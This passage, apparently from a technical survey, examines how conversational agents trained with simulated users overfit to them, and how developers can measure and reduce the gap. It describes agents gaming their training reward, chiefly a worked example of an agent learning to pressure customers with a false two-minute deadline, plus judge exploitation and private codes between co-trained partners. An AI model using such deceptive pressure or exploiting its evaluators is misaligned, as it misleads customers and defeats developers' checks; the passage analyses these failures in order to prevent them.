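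The simulator predicted the agent's performance less accurately for some groups of people than for others. The agent succeeded with 50.6 per cent of Standard American English speakers, with a calibration error of 11.7 points, and with 39.4 per cent of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) speakers, with an error of 20.3 points. The simulated success rates are the same in both comparisons, so the larger error for AAVE speakers comes entirely from how the agent performed with them. Among participants aged 55 and over, the difference in success grew to 19 points, but only 22 of them spoke AAVE. Among participants under 35, the calibration error was as large in India as among AAVE speakers (18.9 points), but differences in success between countries were not statistically significant.

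A developer who trains and tests an agent with one simulated customer would not see these differences, and the training would not reward the agent for reducing them.

### Reacting to an unfamiliar agent

An agent's behaviour changes during training, so a simulated user has to react plausibly to behaviour that its own training data may not contain. *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of this called *counterfactual validation*.

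In one study, 897 people shopped for clothes with a chatbot, producing 4,146 conversations. Without telling the participants, the researchers assigned about 80 per cent of the shopping tasks to a helpful agent and the rest to a deliberately bad one, which misread keywords, focused on irrelevant details and searched the catalogue poorly. Participants reported more frustration (0.16 against 0.06) and less satisfaction (0.23 against 0.38) with the bad agent than with the helpful one.

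For the test, the researchers built two simulated users from conversations with the good agent only, then had them talk to the bad one. A plausible simulated user should become more frustrated and accept fewer recommendations, as people did. One was a Gemini model fine-tuned on the conversations, and the other was the same model without fine-tuning, shown three similar conversations before each reply. Both reacted much as people had. A third simulated user had only a written prompt, which even told it to quit if it became too annoyed. In *ConvApparel*, a shorter account for Google Research, Meshi and Goldman (2026) describe it as unnaturally polite and patient with the bad agent.

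Early in training, an agent may well repeat questions or recommend the wrong product. If the simulated user tolerates this, training does less to discourage it. Later, the agent may behave in ways that no agent in the logs did.

Meshi and colleagues tested their simulators with only one kind of bad agent, and its faults were not designed to exploit the simulated user. Reinforcement learning is a harder test of a simulator because it favours whatever behaviour the simulator overrates. A simulator could react sensibly to an unhelpful agent and still accept any offer that expires in two minutes. The researchers did not train agents with their simulators, and they say the effect on training is an open question.

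The same work shows that a simulator's apparent realism depends heavily on the measure. A classifier trained to tell real conversations from simulated ones gave all three simulators an average probability of only 0.4 per cent of being human. A much simpler classifier that used only word choice was right 92 per cent of the time. By this measure the three simulators were equally unrealistic, yet two of them reacted to the bad agent far more plausibly than the third.

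### Personas closer to real customers

Asking a model to behave more like a real customer can make it less realistic. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* describes a test in which GPT-5-mini was told to reveal information gradually, express doubt and get frustrated after errors. It became less polite, as intended, but expressed doubt in 13 per cent of its messages, about twice the human rate. Its USI fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

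*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (May 2026) searches for such instructions automatically. A language model repeatedly rewrites a program that generates personas, such as a distracted commuter or a customer who is wary of sharing personal details. Each version gets one score for how human a classifier rates the resulting conversations and another for how much of the range of human behaviour the personas cover. Both scores use 19 measures of style and behaviour adapted from *Mind the Sim2Real Gap*. For the customer-service tasks, they also use that paper's conversations with people.

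Sixteen people read retail conversations without knowing whether the customer was real or simulated. They judged the customer to be human in 80.4 per cent of cases with the new personas, 80.0 per cent with real people and 46.5 per cent with the benchmark's usual simulator.

The researchers also fine-tuned two customer-service agents on successful simulated conversations. The first agent's conversations were all with the usual simulator, while some of the second's were with the new personas. In 239 live chats with 36 people, the first agent succeeded 29.5 per cent of the time and the second 36.4 per cent. This is a gain of 6.9 percentage points, or 23 per cent in relative terms, which is the paper's headline figure. If the chats were split evenly between the agents, the standard error of the difference is about 6 points, although the researchers also report that the odds of success doubled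 when they compared the agents task by task. People reported unwanted actions in 18.6 per cent of chats with the first agent and 10.2 per cent with the second.

This result suggests that realistic personas make better training data. But both agents learned by imitating successful conversations, so the experiment cannot show whether an agent trained by reinforcement learning would find and exploit weaknesses in the new personas.

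### The limits of fidelity scores

A simulated user can itself overfit to the score that developers use to improve it. On a set of general chatbot conversations, the classifier in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* gave an average probability of being human of 0.990 to the new personas and 0.989 to real people. Yet on the four behavioural parts of the USI, the personas averaged 49.7 and people 81.4. On clarification, the personas were slightly less like people than the original simulator was. The classifier had learned to distinguish people from that original simulator, so a new simulator could score well while differing from people in other ways.

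Even an accurate score for a simulator may not measure what matters for training. Bernard and Balog (2024), in *Towards a Formal Characterization of User Simulation Objectives in Conversational Information Access*, distinguish two aims. A simulator for training should choose its actions as real users do, for example by rejecting the same kinds of recommendations about as often. A simulator for evaluation should predict how well an agent will perform with people. When they ranked simulators by both standards, one ranking was sometimes the reverse of the other.

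A simulator can match real users' average behaviour without matching their individual choices. Suppose real customers accept 60 per cent of an agent's offers, nearly always the good ones, and a simulated customer accepts 60 per cent at random. The simulator correctly predicts the agent's current success rate, but it rewards good and bad offers equally, so the agent can't learn to make better ones. Bernard and Balog assume that training needs a simulator that behaves like real users. The reversals they report concern two ways of scoring simulators, and do not show that the more similar simulator produces better agents. In the restaurant experiment by Shi and colleagues, people did better with an agent trained on a simulator that readers had rated as less realistic.

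A robotics study tests more directly whether accuracy is enough. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) examines a neural network that predicts how a four-legged robot will move, so that a control policy can learn to walk inside it. Singh fine-tuned 18 copies of the published network on data from a separate physics model. All 18 predicted movement in that model better than the original did, both one step and eight steps ahead. But when Singh trained a policy inside each copy and ran it in the physics model, the policies from 13 copies failed, whereas policies trained in the original network had walked.

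This may be because a policy still learning to walk gets into positions that the recordings do not cover. The published recording contains 200 seconds of steady trotting and no falls. A network can predict such data well and still be wrong about what happens after a stumble. Errors also build up when a network runs on its own predictions. Networks trained to predict a single step did so more accurately than others, but after two seconds their errors were at least twice as large.

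The audit has a single author and covers one robot in simulation, so it establishes only that better prediction does not always produce better policies. A secondary test ranked the networks well by taking a policy already known to walk and running it in each network. The equivalent for dialogue would be to have an agent with a known success rate among real customers talk to each simulated customer.

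The USI has a similar weakness. It mostly compares average rates of behaviour, so a simulator could score well while giving almost the same reply every time the agent repeats a successful phrase. DeepSeek-V3.1 has the highest score on the index, yet when its successor, DeepSeek-V3.2, played the customer at a low temperature in the *LOGIGEN* experiment, the trained agent's scores with GPT-4.1 rose and then fell. The two versions may differ, however, and the low temperature could have made DeepSeek-V3.2 a less faithful simulator.

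## Whether changing the simulated user prevents the failure

Developers can make the simulated user more varied, make it more realistic, or train it alongside the agent. The earlier example with three strategies shows what each change has to achieve. The competent strategy, A, succeeded with 70 per cent of simulated customers and 65 per cent of real ones. The false deadline, B, succeeded with 95 per cent of simulated customers and 10 per cent of real ones. Training ends up favouring B because B earns more reward in simulation.

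A more realistic simulator removes that incentive if it accepts the deadline less than 70 per cent of the time, so it doesn't have to match people exactly. A varied pool removes it if enough of the simulators resist the deadline. Suppose a share q of the training dialogues uses simulators that accept the deadline 95 per cent of the time, and the rest use simulators that react as people do. B then succeeds with probability 0.10 + 0.85q and A with probability 0.65 + 0.05q, so A is ahead when q is below 0.69. If every simulator in the pool has the same weakness, q is 1 and the pool doesn't help. A simulator that learns helps only if its own reward favours rejecting the deadline.

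### Choosing among several simulators

*One Cannot Stand for Everyone!* (2023) introduces MUST, a method for training a booking agent with several simulated users. An agent trained with a fixed mixture of simulators can overfit to some and learn too little from others. MUST therefore treats the choice of simulator as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options and uses the results to guide later choices. MUST tracks how well the agent does with each simulator and chooses the ones it handles badly more often, while still using the others so that the agent doesn't forget how to serve them. The resulting agent outperformed agents trained with one simulator, including in tests with people and with unseen simulators.

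In the deadline example, this kind of choice could change whether A or B earns more. If three simulators accept the deadline, one resists it, and all four are used equally, q is 0.75 and B earns 0.74 against A's 0.69. An agent that uses B fails mostly with the resistant simulator, so MUST would pick that simulator more often. Once its share rises from 25 to 35 per cent, A earns 0.68 and B earns 0.65.

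But a simulator may also be hard to serve because it is faulty, and practising with it then teaches the agent to cope with its faults. *High-Quality Diversification for Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021) addresses this problem with I-SEE (Intermittent Short Extension Ensemble), which adds an ensemble of varied user models to a model of how a typical user chooses the next dialogue act. The agent practises with the ensemble only occasionally and for short stretches, because the varied models make mistakes that can spread into the agent's policy. I-SEE improved several existing agents on MultiWOZ, a collection of human conversations about hotels, trains and other bookings. This result supports adding a limited amount of variety to training, but it does not necessarily show better transfer to people.

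### Asking one model for several replies

Verbalized Sampling gets more varied customer replies from a single language model. The developer asks the model for several possible next messages and an estimated probability for each, and a program picks one at random with those probabilities. After an offer to cancel and rebook, for example, the model might list acceptance at 55 per cent, a question about the refund at 20, refusal at 15 and a request for a supervisor at 10.

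Raising the temperature only flattens the probabilities the model already assigns to its replies. Asking the model for a list of replies changes the task, because a typical list contains several different replies. If this lowered the share of offers the simulated customer accepts from 95 to 55 per cent, the share of dialogues with five acceptances in a row would fall from 77 to 5 per cent.

The rewards within a GRPO group would also differ more often. When each of four attempts has a 95 per cent chance of success, all four succeed 81 per cent of the time, and the agent learns nothing from them. With a 55 per cent chance, all four succeed or all four fail in only 13 per cent of groups. Some of the extra differences would be due to luck, however, because the same agent message can earn 1 in one attempt and 0 in another.

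The listed probabilities are the model's estimates of how people will respond. If real customers refuse 40 per cent of offers, a list that puts refusal at 15 per cent still overstates the agent's performance. But the agent encounters refusals in training, so it can learn to make a second offer.

Yu and colleagues tested Verbalized Sampling in reinforcement learning. They call it *simulator collapse* when a simulator's replies cluster around one dominant type. Their experiments covered charity appeals (Persuasion for Good), customer service (τ²-bench) and cooperation between coding agents (CooperBench). Verbalized Sampling raised held-out success by up to 9% over training with a single simulator. Training the agent with a population of simulators that also learn raised the gain to as much as 14%.

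The paper's abstract gives both gains as maxima and does not specify whether they are relative or in percentage points. A rise from 50 to 54.5 per cent, for instance, is a relative gain of 9 per cent but a gain of only 4.5 points. The abstract also reports a "similar gain on real users" from the human study, which is direct evidence that changing the simulated user can improve results with people, but it gives too little detail to compare the two methods. The advantage of varied replies fits the *LOGIGEN* experiment, in which the agent trained with a higher-temperature customer avoided the decline.

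### Customers whose messages arrive incomplete

Bao and colleagues found no reliable benefit from another kind of variety, the partly inaudible customers described earlier. Some agents trained at a fixed rate of loss, some at rates that rotated between 0, 20 and 40 per cent, and some at a rate that rose gradually from 0 to 40 per cent. The table gives percentage success rates for 4-billion-parameter agents on τ²-bench's retail tasks and on ToolWOZ, a set of booking tasks.

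| Sentences lost in training | τ²-bench, none lost | τ²-bench, 40% lost | ToolWOZ, none lost | ToolWOZ, 40% lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.7 | 32.0 | 77.3 | 69.0 |
| None | 53.9 | 41.2 | 85.5 | 74.6 |
| 40% | 47.1 | 39.2 | 85.9 | 74.8 |
| Rates in rotation | 40.6 | 41.7 | 86.1 | 77.8 |
| Rising rate | 44.8 | 36.5 | 86.5 | 75.4 |

The agent trained on complete messages handled lost sentences about as well as the agents trained with sentences missing. On ToolWOZ, rotating the loss rates during training gave a 3.2-point advantage at 40 per cent loss, but three training runs with identical settings differed by up to 6.1 points.

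This experiment varied how much of each message the agent received, but gpt-oss-120b wrote all the messages. An agent that relied on that model's readiness to agree could have continued to do so. The result is therefore evidence against the idea that variety makes up for missing information, but it does not show whether varying the user's reactions prevents overfitting.

In a smaller exploratory test, Bao and colleagues did change the model simulating the user, training one agent with the 20-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss and another with the 120-billion-parameter version. After four passes through the tasks, each agent outscored the other when tested with its own simulator, by 3.9 and 8.8 points. After eight passes, the order had reversed. An agent can therefore look specialised to its simulator at one checkpoint and not at a later one.

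A change to the learning algorithm seemed to help more than the changes to the customer. Before each action, the agent writes down what the task needs, what is missing and what its recent tool calls returned. The algorithm then compares turns from different attempts that reached the same situation, instead of giving every turn in a dialogue the same credit. The 4-billion-parameter agent trained and tested with 40 per cent loss on ToolWOZ reached 81.5 per cent with this method and 74.8 per cent with GRPO. The method also began with brief supervised training on 33 of the model's own dialogues, so the change in how credit is assigned may not account for the whole difference.

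### A frozen simulator trained on human conversations

*MIMESIS* aimed for both realism and variety. It first trained a 9-billion-parameter model to predict people's next messages, using 21.2 million examples. It then used 2,155 conversations whose users had recorded why they sent their messages and what they thought of the replies. The final stage was reinforcement learning, which included customer-support scenarios where the simulated customer could show 13 kinds of awkward behaviour, such as judging an answer by an unstated standard, adding requirements late in the conversation or refusing to answer a clarifying question. A third of these scenarios called for no special behaviour.

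The reward for the support scenarios was

(2.0e + 1.5p + 1.0n + 0.5c) / 5

where e measures whether the assigned behaviour appears, p whether it comes at a suitable moment, n how natural the conversation is, and c whether the customer keeps to the scenario's facts and policies. If each score runs from 0 to 1, a customer who contradicts the facts but does everything else perfectly still earns 0.9. Some of the resulting difficulty could therefore be of a kind that no real customer presents.

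Once frozen, the agent trained with this simulator scored higher with all nine unseen user models than an agent trained by the same algorithm with GPT-5.5 as the simulated user, averaging 29.5 compared with 26.1. The advantage ranged from 1.5 points with Claude Opus 5 to 4.6 points with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Three of the eight test environments were absent from the agents' training.

All nine comparisons use the same trained agents, so they are weaker evidence than nine independent experiments would be. But the advantage averaged 3.4 points both with the four purpose-built simulators and with the five general models, so a resemblance between MIMESIS and the other purpose-built simulators does not explain it.

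Habits specific to OpenAI's models do not seem to explain why the agent trained with GPT-5.5 did worse than the agent trained with the purpose-built user. Such habits should have helped it with GPT-5.6, but it trailed by 4.3 points there, more than with most of the other users. The agent trained with the purpose-built user may instead have had better practice. The comparison omits the agents' scores with their own training simulators, so the transfer gap cannot be calculated.

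*MIMESIS* also argues that purpose-built simulators match the difficulty of serving people more closely than general models do. It reports that a GPT-5.5 agent succeeds in 63.6 per cent of *τ-bench* conversations with people and in 82.4 to 84.4 per cent when one of three leading general models plays the customer. But *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* measured the same 63.6 per cent with people for GPT-5.2, an older agent. If *MIMESIS* took its human figure from that experiment, part of the difference reflects a better agent rather than an easier customer.

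### Matching the user in the test

*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* compares a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model role-playing the user with the same model after fine-tuning, which the paper calls calibration. It also includes an agent trained on fixed conversation histories, with no simulated user. The table gives means and standard deviations over three runs.

| Training | Document editing (BLEU) | Mathematics (% correct) |
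|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 ± 1.5 | 82.3 ± 0.6 |
| Fixed histories | 33.8 ± 1.8 | 85.0 ± 0.0 |
| Role-played user | 26.1 ± 1.2 | 89.3 ± 3.4 |
| Fine-tuned user | 34.6 ± 1.0 | 91.5 ± 1.3 |

Fine-tuning the simulated user removed the loss in editing. Conversations also became shorter, at about 2,300 tokens compared with 4,000 for the agent trained with the role-played user. The fine-tuned user's other advantages are less certain, because its leads over fixed histories in editing and over the role-played user in mathematics are both smaller than the variation between runs.

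The paper describes the fine-tuning data as real human interactions, but according to its appendix, a larger model, Qwen3-235B, played the user in them. The same model played the user in the tests, so the fine-tuned simulator was imitating the test user. The experiment is therefore good evidence that it helps to match the simulator to the users an agent will meet, but it doesn't show that the simulator resembled people.

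A simulator trained on real conversations can still match people's wording better than their objections. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* fine-tuned Gemma models on WildChat and had them write a private assessment of each assistant reply before answering. At 27 billion parameters, the fine-tuned simulator predicted real users' words better than a role-played one, with a perplexity of 3.1 against 15.3 (lower is better). But it was slightly worse at criticising the assistant when real users had done so, with an F1 score of 69.9 against 72.4. (F1 penalises both missed and misplaced criticism.) The smaller fine-tuned models scored higher than their role-played counterparts on this measure.

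The timing of criticism matters more than its wording for an agent that benefits from early agreement. These simulators can also supply the reward, since each private assessment includes a rating from 1 to 5. Using this rating instead of a separate judge more than halves the computation, but any phrase that wins over the simulated user can then raise the reward directly.

### When the simulated user learns too

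Co-training can remove an exploit after the agent has found it. It can also make the problem worse if the simulated user shares the agent's reward, because both are then rewarded when the user accepts a false deadline.

*Multi-Agent Task-Oriented Dialog Policy Learning with Role-Aware Reward Decomposition* (2020) trains a simulated user and a booking agent together. Only the user knows the goal and only the agent can search the database, so they have to exchange information. The method separates the rewards for the two roles.

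Partners like these could still settle on a private code. For example, the simulated user might open with "Hello" when it wants a cheap hotel and "Hi" when it wants an expensive one. Both partners would score well without discussing the price, and a person who happened to type "Hi" would get the expensive hotel. Pairing each partner with one from outside the training run, as the 2020 paper does, can expose such a code.

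Private codes also make the language less like human usage. To counter this, Liu, Ou and colleagues (2022), in *Jointly Reinforced User Simulator and Task-oriented Dialog System with Simplified Generative Architecture*, alternated reinforcement learning with an equal amount of supervised learning on human conversations. They also updated one partner at a time, since a partner that keeps changing makes learning unstable. The simulated user learned for 100 cycles of 128 dialogues with the agent frozen, and then the agent learned for 100 cycles with the user frozen.

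On recorded MultiWOZ conversations, the final agent had a success rate of 74.0 per cent, compared with 70.7 per cent for an agent trained with the original simulated user and 71.5 per cent for supervised training alone. Both reinforcement-learning agents trained against a frozen simulated user, so the 3.3-point difference between them must come from what the user had learned beforehand, or from chance. Recorded conversations cannot react to the agent, so this test is weak evidence of how the agent would handle a new customer.

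Self-play can end in stalemate. In *Breaking the Impasse*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to trade resources with a copy of itself. The player with the more valuable holdings at the end won, and the game was a draw if the holdings were equal in value or the turns ran out. Training reward and game length rose, but the win rate against a held-out opponent, a frozen Gemini 2.0, fell even though the training partner was not frozen.

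To track the problem, Wang, Luo and colleagues measure how varied the results are:

H = −(1 / ln 3) × Σ p ln p

where the sum runs over the probabilities p of a win, a draw and a loss. H is 1 if all three are equally likely. It is 0.10 if 98 per cent of games are draws and the rest split evenly between wins and losses. When nearly every game ends the same way, nearly every return equals the expected return, so the advantages approach zero.

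Vanishing advantages explain why the agent stops improving, but not why it gets worse, since without updates its weights would stay the same. The decline must come from earlier updates or from another part of training. Some of the fall in win rate may be due to draws, because an agent that has learned to stall until the game ends wins fewer games without necessarily losing more.

The proposed remedy changes the baseline, which is the expected return that the algorithm subtracts from each result to get its advantage. It moves the baseline towards the highest average return seen so far for the most common result, and towards the lowest for rare results. Suppose nearly all games are draws, which are worth 0, the highest and lowest averages so far are 0.3 and −0.2, and the correction has a strength of 0.95. A draw then has an advantage of −0.29 instead of 0, and a rare win has +1.19 instead of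 +1, so training pushes the agent away from draws. The agent trained with this correction won 43.7 per cent of games against Gemini 2.0, compared with 15 to 24 per cent for agents trained by four existing methods and 0.4 per cent for the untrained model.

Using a population of learning simulators, as Yu and colleagues did, should make private codes harder to sustain, because a code the agent shares with one simulator fails with the others. A population may not prevent drift, however, since all the simulators could move away from human language together.

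### Why the results on variety conflict

Varied simulators helped in MUST and in the experiments by Yu and colleagues, but in *IB-RL*, an agent trained with three frozen models did about 20 points worse than an agent trained with one of them. One possible reason is that an agent can often tell which model it is talking to. Different language models write in recognisable styles, so the agent could learn to use the false deadline with a customer who writes long, polite messages and the competent strategy with one who is brief. The calculation with q assumes that the agent uses one strategy for everybody, but if it adapts to each simulator, a pool gives it several partners to exploit. Verbalized Sampling is harder to exploit because an agent that recognises the model still doesn't know which reply the program will pick.

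Adapting to each partner would explain a failure to transfer, but the *IB-RL* agent may have learned too little to exploit any partner. MUST and I-SEE both control how often the agent trains with each simulator. For a small model, this may matter more than the number of simulators. No experiment with current language-model agents has compared a fixed pool with an adaptive one using the same simulators.

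The evidence for realism also doesn't separate its effect from that of variety. *MIMESIS* changed the training data, the range of behaviour and the underlying model at once. The fine-tuned WildChat simulator, which produced the assistant that people preferred, had learned from many different users, so it too was probably more varied than the role-played one.

Separating the effects of variety and realism would require four simulated customers built from the same base model. Two would be role-played and two fine-tuned on real customers' messages. In each pair, one would keep the same profile throughout training and the other would get a new profile for each dialogue. The agent, tasks, judge and number of dialogues would stay the same. If variety matters more than realism, people should do better with the agent trained on the varied, role-played customer than with the one trained on the fixed,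 fine-tuned customer, and worse if realism matters more. If an agent needs both, only the varied, fine-tuned customer should produce a clear gain.

The WildChat experiment covered part of this design, but it had no fine-tuned user restricted to one profile, and people tried only two of its trained assistants. Because a new profile may not change a simulator's behaviour, the researchers would also have to send each simulator the same agent message many times, count how often it accepts, refuses or asks a question, and check that the two varied customers are about equally unpredictable.

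The test would be expensive. If one agent succeeds with 60 per cent of people and another with 67 per cent, researchers would need roughly 740 conversations with each agent to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. They would also need several training runs for each simulated customer, because a 7-point difference is barely larger than the 6.1-point spread that Bao and colleagues found between runs with identical settings.

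## Tests to run before release

A more varied or realistic simulated user reduces the risk of overfitting, but the developer still has to check whether a particular agent has overfitted and choose which checkpoint to release. Simulated dialogues are cheap enough that the developer can run them on every saved checkpoint. Trials with people cost more, so the developer runs them last and on only a few candidates.

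### Scoring the checkpoints

The first test should compare the model before reinforcement learning with about eight checkpoints spread over the run. Each version should be scored on tasks absent from training, with the training simulator and at least two held-out simulators. The tools, judge and sampling settings should stay the same throughout. At 350 dialogues per score, nine versions and three simulators require 9,450 dialogues, less than a tenth of the number in the training run by Suh and colleagues.

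The held-out simulators should have different origins, because similar models can be wrong in the same direction. In *MIMESIS*, a GPT-5.5 agent's success rates with the three leading general models as simulated users were within two points of one another, and all were well above the reported rate with people. With two small Qwen3.5 models, the agent's success rate was about 15 points below the reported rate with people. A developer who used two of the leading models might have mistaken their agreement for evidence that the results were accurate. A general model from another company and a simulator fine-tuned on real customers' messages would make a better pair. A rule-based user can also work for simple tasks. If the agent will negotiate with copies of itself after release, the tests should also include self-play.

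Plotting all the curves on one chart makes it easier to spot a held-out score that falls while the training score rises or holds, as the GPT-4.1 scores did in *LOGIGEN*. If both held-out curves turn down at about the same step, a peculiarity of one simulator probably isn't the cause. If the training score falls as well, the run may have collapsed.

Developers with records of real users talking to their earlier agents can check their simulators against them. *DIAL* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2025) did this for Ash, a mental-health support chatbot from Slingshot AI. The paper compared how often 14 chatbot models made mistakes, such as invalidating replies, with real and simulated users. With simulators fine-tuned on real sessions, the chatbots made mistakes in 3.07 to 3.31 per cent of their messages, close to the rate of 3.02 per cent with real users. But the simulator fine-tuned on the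 most sessions was mediocre at predicting which chatbots made more mistakes, with a correlation of 0.53. Two rounds of further training, in which it learned to fool a classifier that separates real from simulated users, raised the correlation to 0.82.

With only 14 chatbots, the 95 per cent interval for that 0.82 runs from about 0.51 to 0.94. Averaging four versions of the simulator gave 0.80, almost as good as the best one, which helps because a developer usually doesn't know beforehand which simulator is best. But Zhu and colleagues did not train a chatbot against their simulators. An agent trained that way could learn a simulator's errors and score well with it but do badly with people, even if the simulator ranked other agents correctly.

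### Reading a matrix of agents and simulators

A developer who has trained agents with several simulators can test every agent with every simulator. The success rates below, in per cent, are invented. Users A and B are general models from two companies, role-playing users. User C is a model fine-tuned on customers' messages, and none of the agents trained with user D.

| Agent | User A | User B | User C | User D |
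|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 40 | 38 | 25 | 30 |
| Trained with A | 82 | 60 | 31 | 42 |
| Trained with B | 66 | 78 | 37 | 47 |
| Trained with C | 70 | 69 | 58 | 61 |

The diagonal (82, 78 and 58) gives each trained agent's score with its own simulator. The agent trained with A scores highest and the agent trained with C lowest, but C is also a harder simulator, since the untrained agent scores 15 points lower with C than with A.

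Every agent in a column serves the same user, so the scores within a column are comparable. Column D is the most informative because no agent trained with that user. The agent trained with C leads that column by 14 points, and the agent trained with A does worst.

Each row shows one agent's scores with different simulated users. The agent trained with A scores 82 with A and 42 with D, but some of that drop may be because D is a harder user. Subtracting the untrained agent's scores gives the gain from training, which is 42 points with A and 12 with D, so 29 per cent of the improvement carried over to D. The agent trained with C gained 33 points with C and 31 with D, so 94 per cent carried over.

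Subtracting scores can mislead when a harder user lowers a skilled agent's score by more points than an unskilled agent's, as happens if some customers hang up whatever the agent does. The untrained agent's score with D is three quarters of its score with A. At the same ratio, the agent trained with A would score 0.75 × 82 = 61.5 with D, but it scores 42. The agent trained with C scores 61 with D, which shows that a higher score is possible.

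The result depends heavily on the choice of held-out simulator. The agent trained with A gained 22 points with B but only 6 with C, perhaps because A and B behave similarly. A developer who tested the agent only with B would conclude that about half of the improvement had carried over.

In a study by Bao and colleagues, comparison with the untrained agent changes the conclusion. Their 4-billion-parameter agent trained on complete messages, and its success on τ²-bench fell by 12.7 points when 40 per cent of the customer's sentences were missing. The untrained agent lost 14.7 points, so the trained agent's drop does not show that it overfitted to clear customers. The agent trained with 40 per cent of sentences missing lost only about 8 points, but this was because it did worse with complete messages.

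Readers cannot always interpret published benchmark scores this way. In its main table, *LOGIGEN* leaves the simulated customer blank for 10 of the 28 agents it compares with its own, and lists only one for each of the rest. A useful report would name at least two simulated users and give a separate score for each, along with the version, prompt and temperature.

### Changing one thing at a time

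A low score in a new test can have several causes, and a test that changes everything at once cannot separate them. WildBench, for example, gave Suh and colleagues' assistants new conversations, a new format and new judges. To find the cause, developers can make one change at a time:

| Change | Keep the same | A drop suggests |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks | Simulator and judge | Memorised tasks |
| New simulator | Tasks and judge | Dependence on the training simulator |
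| New judge | The saved dialogues | Exploitation of the judge |

Suppose the agent trained with user A scores 85 on its training tasks with A, 82 on new tasks with A, and 42 on those new tasks with user D. Memorisation accounts for about 3 points, the drop between training tasks and new tasks with A. The developer then rescores the saved dialogues with a database check, which needs no new conversations. If the check passes 80 per cent of the dialogues with A and 41 per cent of those with D, almost none of the gap between the two users comes from the judge. If it passes only 50 per cent of the dialogues with A, most of the gap comes from the judge. The untrained agent's dialogues need rescoring too, since the judge may have been too generous from the start.

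Changing only one aspect of a simulated user is difficult. Bao and colleagues point out that a prompt asking for vaguer replies can also alter what the user knows and wants, so they removed sentences from the finished messages instead.

Developers can also edit a single message in a saved dialogue and let the conversation continue from there. For example, they could take 100 dialogues in which the agent says that its offer expires in two minutes, delete that sentence, and have the simulator reply again. If acceptance falls from 95 to 60 per cent with the training simulator but barely changes with the held-out ones, the sentence raises acceptance only with the training simulator. Bao and colleagues used the same technique on 150 booking dialogues, restoring a customer's missing words to see how much they had mattered.

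### How many dialogues to run

With 500 independent dialogues, a success rate near 50 per cent has a 95 per cent margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500) = 0.044, or 4.4 points.

For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change from p₁ to p₂ at the 5 per cent significance level, each checkpoint needs about

7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

dialogues, where 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)². A fall from 70 to 60 per cent takes 7.84 × 0.45 / 0.01 = 353 dialogues per checkpoint, and a fall from 70 to 65 per cent takes about 1,370. Measuring how much a gap has widened is less precise because it combines four scores. With 500 dialogues for each score, all near 50 per cent, the margin is 8.8 points.

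Testing both checkpoints on the same tasks reduces the margin of error on the difference between their scores, because a hard task lowers both. Suppose an agent completes 245 of 350 tasks at an earlier checkpoint and 210 at a later one. If 60 tasks changed from success to failure and 25 from failure to success, the 10-point fall has a margin of error of 5.1 points, compared with 7.0 if each checkpoint had its own set of tasks. For paired pass-or-fail results, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists McNemar's test, which uses only the 85 tasks whose result changed. Pairing does not remove random variation in the simulator's replies, and Bao and colleagues found that fixing a random seed did not make their simulator's replies repeatable.

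Repeated attempts at a task add less information than new tasks. If each task gets k attempts and the results of those attempts have a correlation of ρ, then n dialogues are worth only

n / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With 100 tasks, five attempts at each and ρ = 0.2, 500 dialogues are worth 278, and the margin near 50 per cent grows from 4.4 to 5.9 points. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a memory test for coding agents, therefore treats 180 runs of 60 test sequences as 60 units. *OpenGameEval* (2026) gave each model 16 attempts at 84 programming tasks, 1,344 in all, and the smallest difference it could reliably detect between a typical pair of models was still 9.2 points.

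It is easy to overestimate a test's ability to detect small differences. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) describes a planned experiment with 288 starting points from 144 tasks, each run three times per condition. In an earlier draft, the smallest detectable difference was 4 to 5 points, but the corrected calculation gives 8 to 10.

A simple way to handle both pairing and repetition is to average the attempts at each task for each checkpoint, subtract one checkpoint's average from the other's, and calculate the margin from how much these differences vary between tasks. Alternatively, the software library *evalci* (2026) can handle repeated attempts by resampling whole tasks instead of single dialogues.

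These numbers are enough to judge one finished agent, but a developer who wants to show that a new simulator *trains* better agents also needs several training runs with each simulator. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), which benchmarks coding agents, estimates the runs needed per condition as 16 × sd² / gap², where sd is the standard deviation between identical runs and gap is the difference to be detected. Bao and colleagues' 6.1-point spread over three runs suggests a standard deviation of roughly 3.6 points. Detecting a 5-point improvement would then take 16 × 3.6² / 5², or eight to nine runs with each simulator.

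### Choosing a checkpoint without spoiling the test

The highest score among several checkpoints usually overstates that checkpoint's true success rate. If ten checkpoints all have a true success rate of 50 per cent and each is tested in 500 dialogues on its own set of tasks, the highest score will be about 3.4 percentage points too high on average. Later checkpoints will then seem to have declined, even though the true rate never changed. Using half of the tasks to find the peak and the other half to measure the fall avoids this error.

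Comparing every pair among ten checkpoints takes 45 tests, and about two would reach the 5 per cent level by chance. *evalci* offers Holm's correction, which requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/45, the next below 0.05/44, and so on until one fails. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) fits one statistical model to all the scores, so that every comparison accounts for how hard each question is.

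Suppose a developer picks the checkpoint that does best with simulated user D. Retesting it with D on new tasks corrects for luck in the first scores, but D is no longer an independent test. The checkpoint may have scored best because its habits happen to suit D, and it would then do well with D on new tasks too. The same problem builds up when a developer repeatedly adjusts the training simulator, retrains the agent and tests it with D.

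Developers should use one held-out simulator to choose checkpoints and another for a single final test. If they train the agent further because it did poorly on the final test, they need a new simulator for the next final test.

### Searching for users who make the agent fail

Even several held-out simulators may fail to expose a fault. An adversarial search looks for faults by adapting the simulated user to the agent's weaknesses. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) presents StressSim, which keeps the customer's goal fixed and searches for the way of pursuing it that causes the agent the most trouble.

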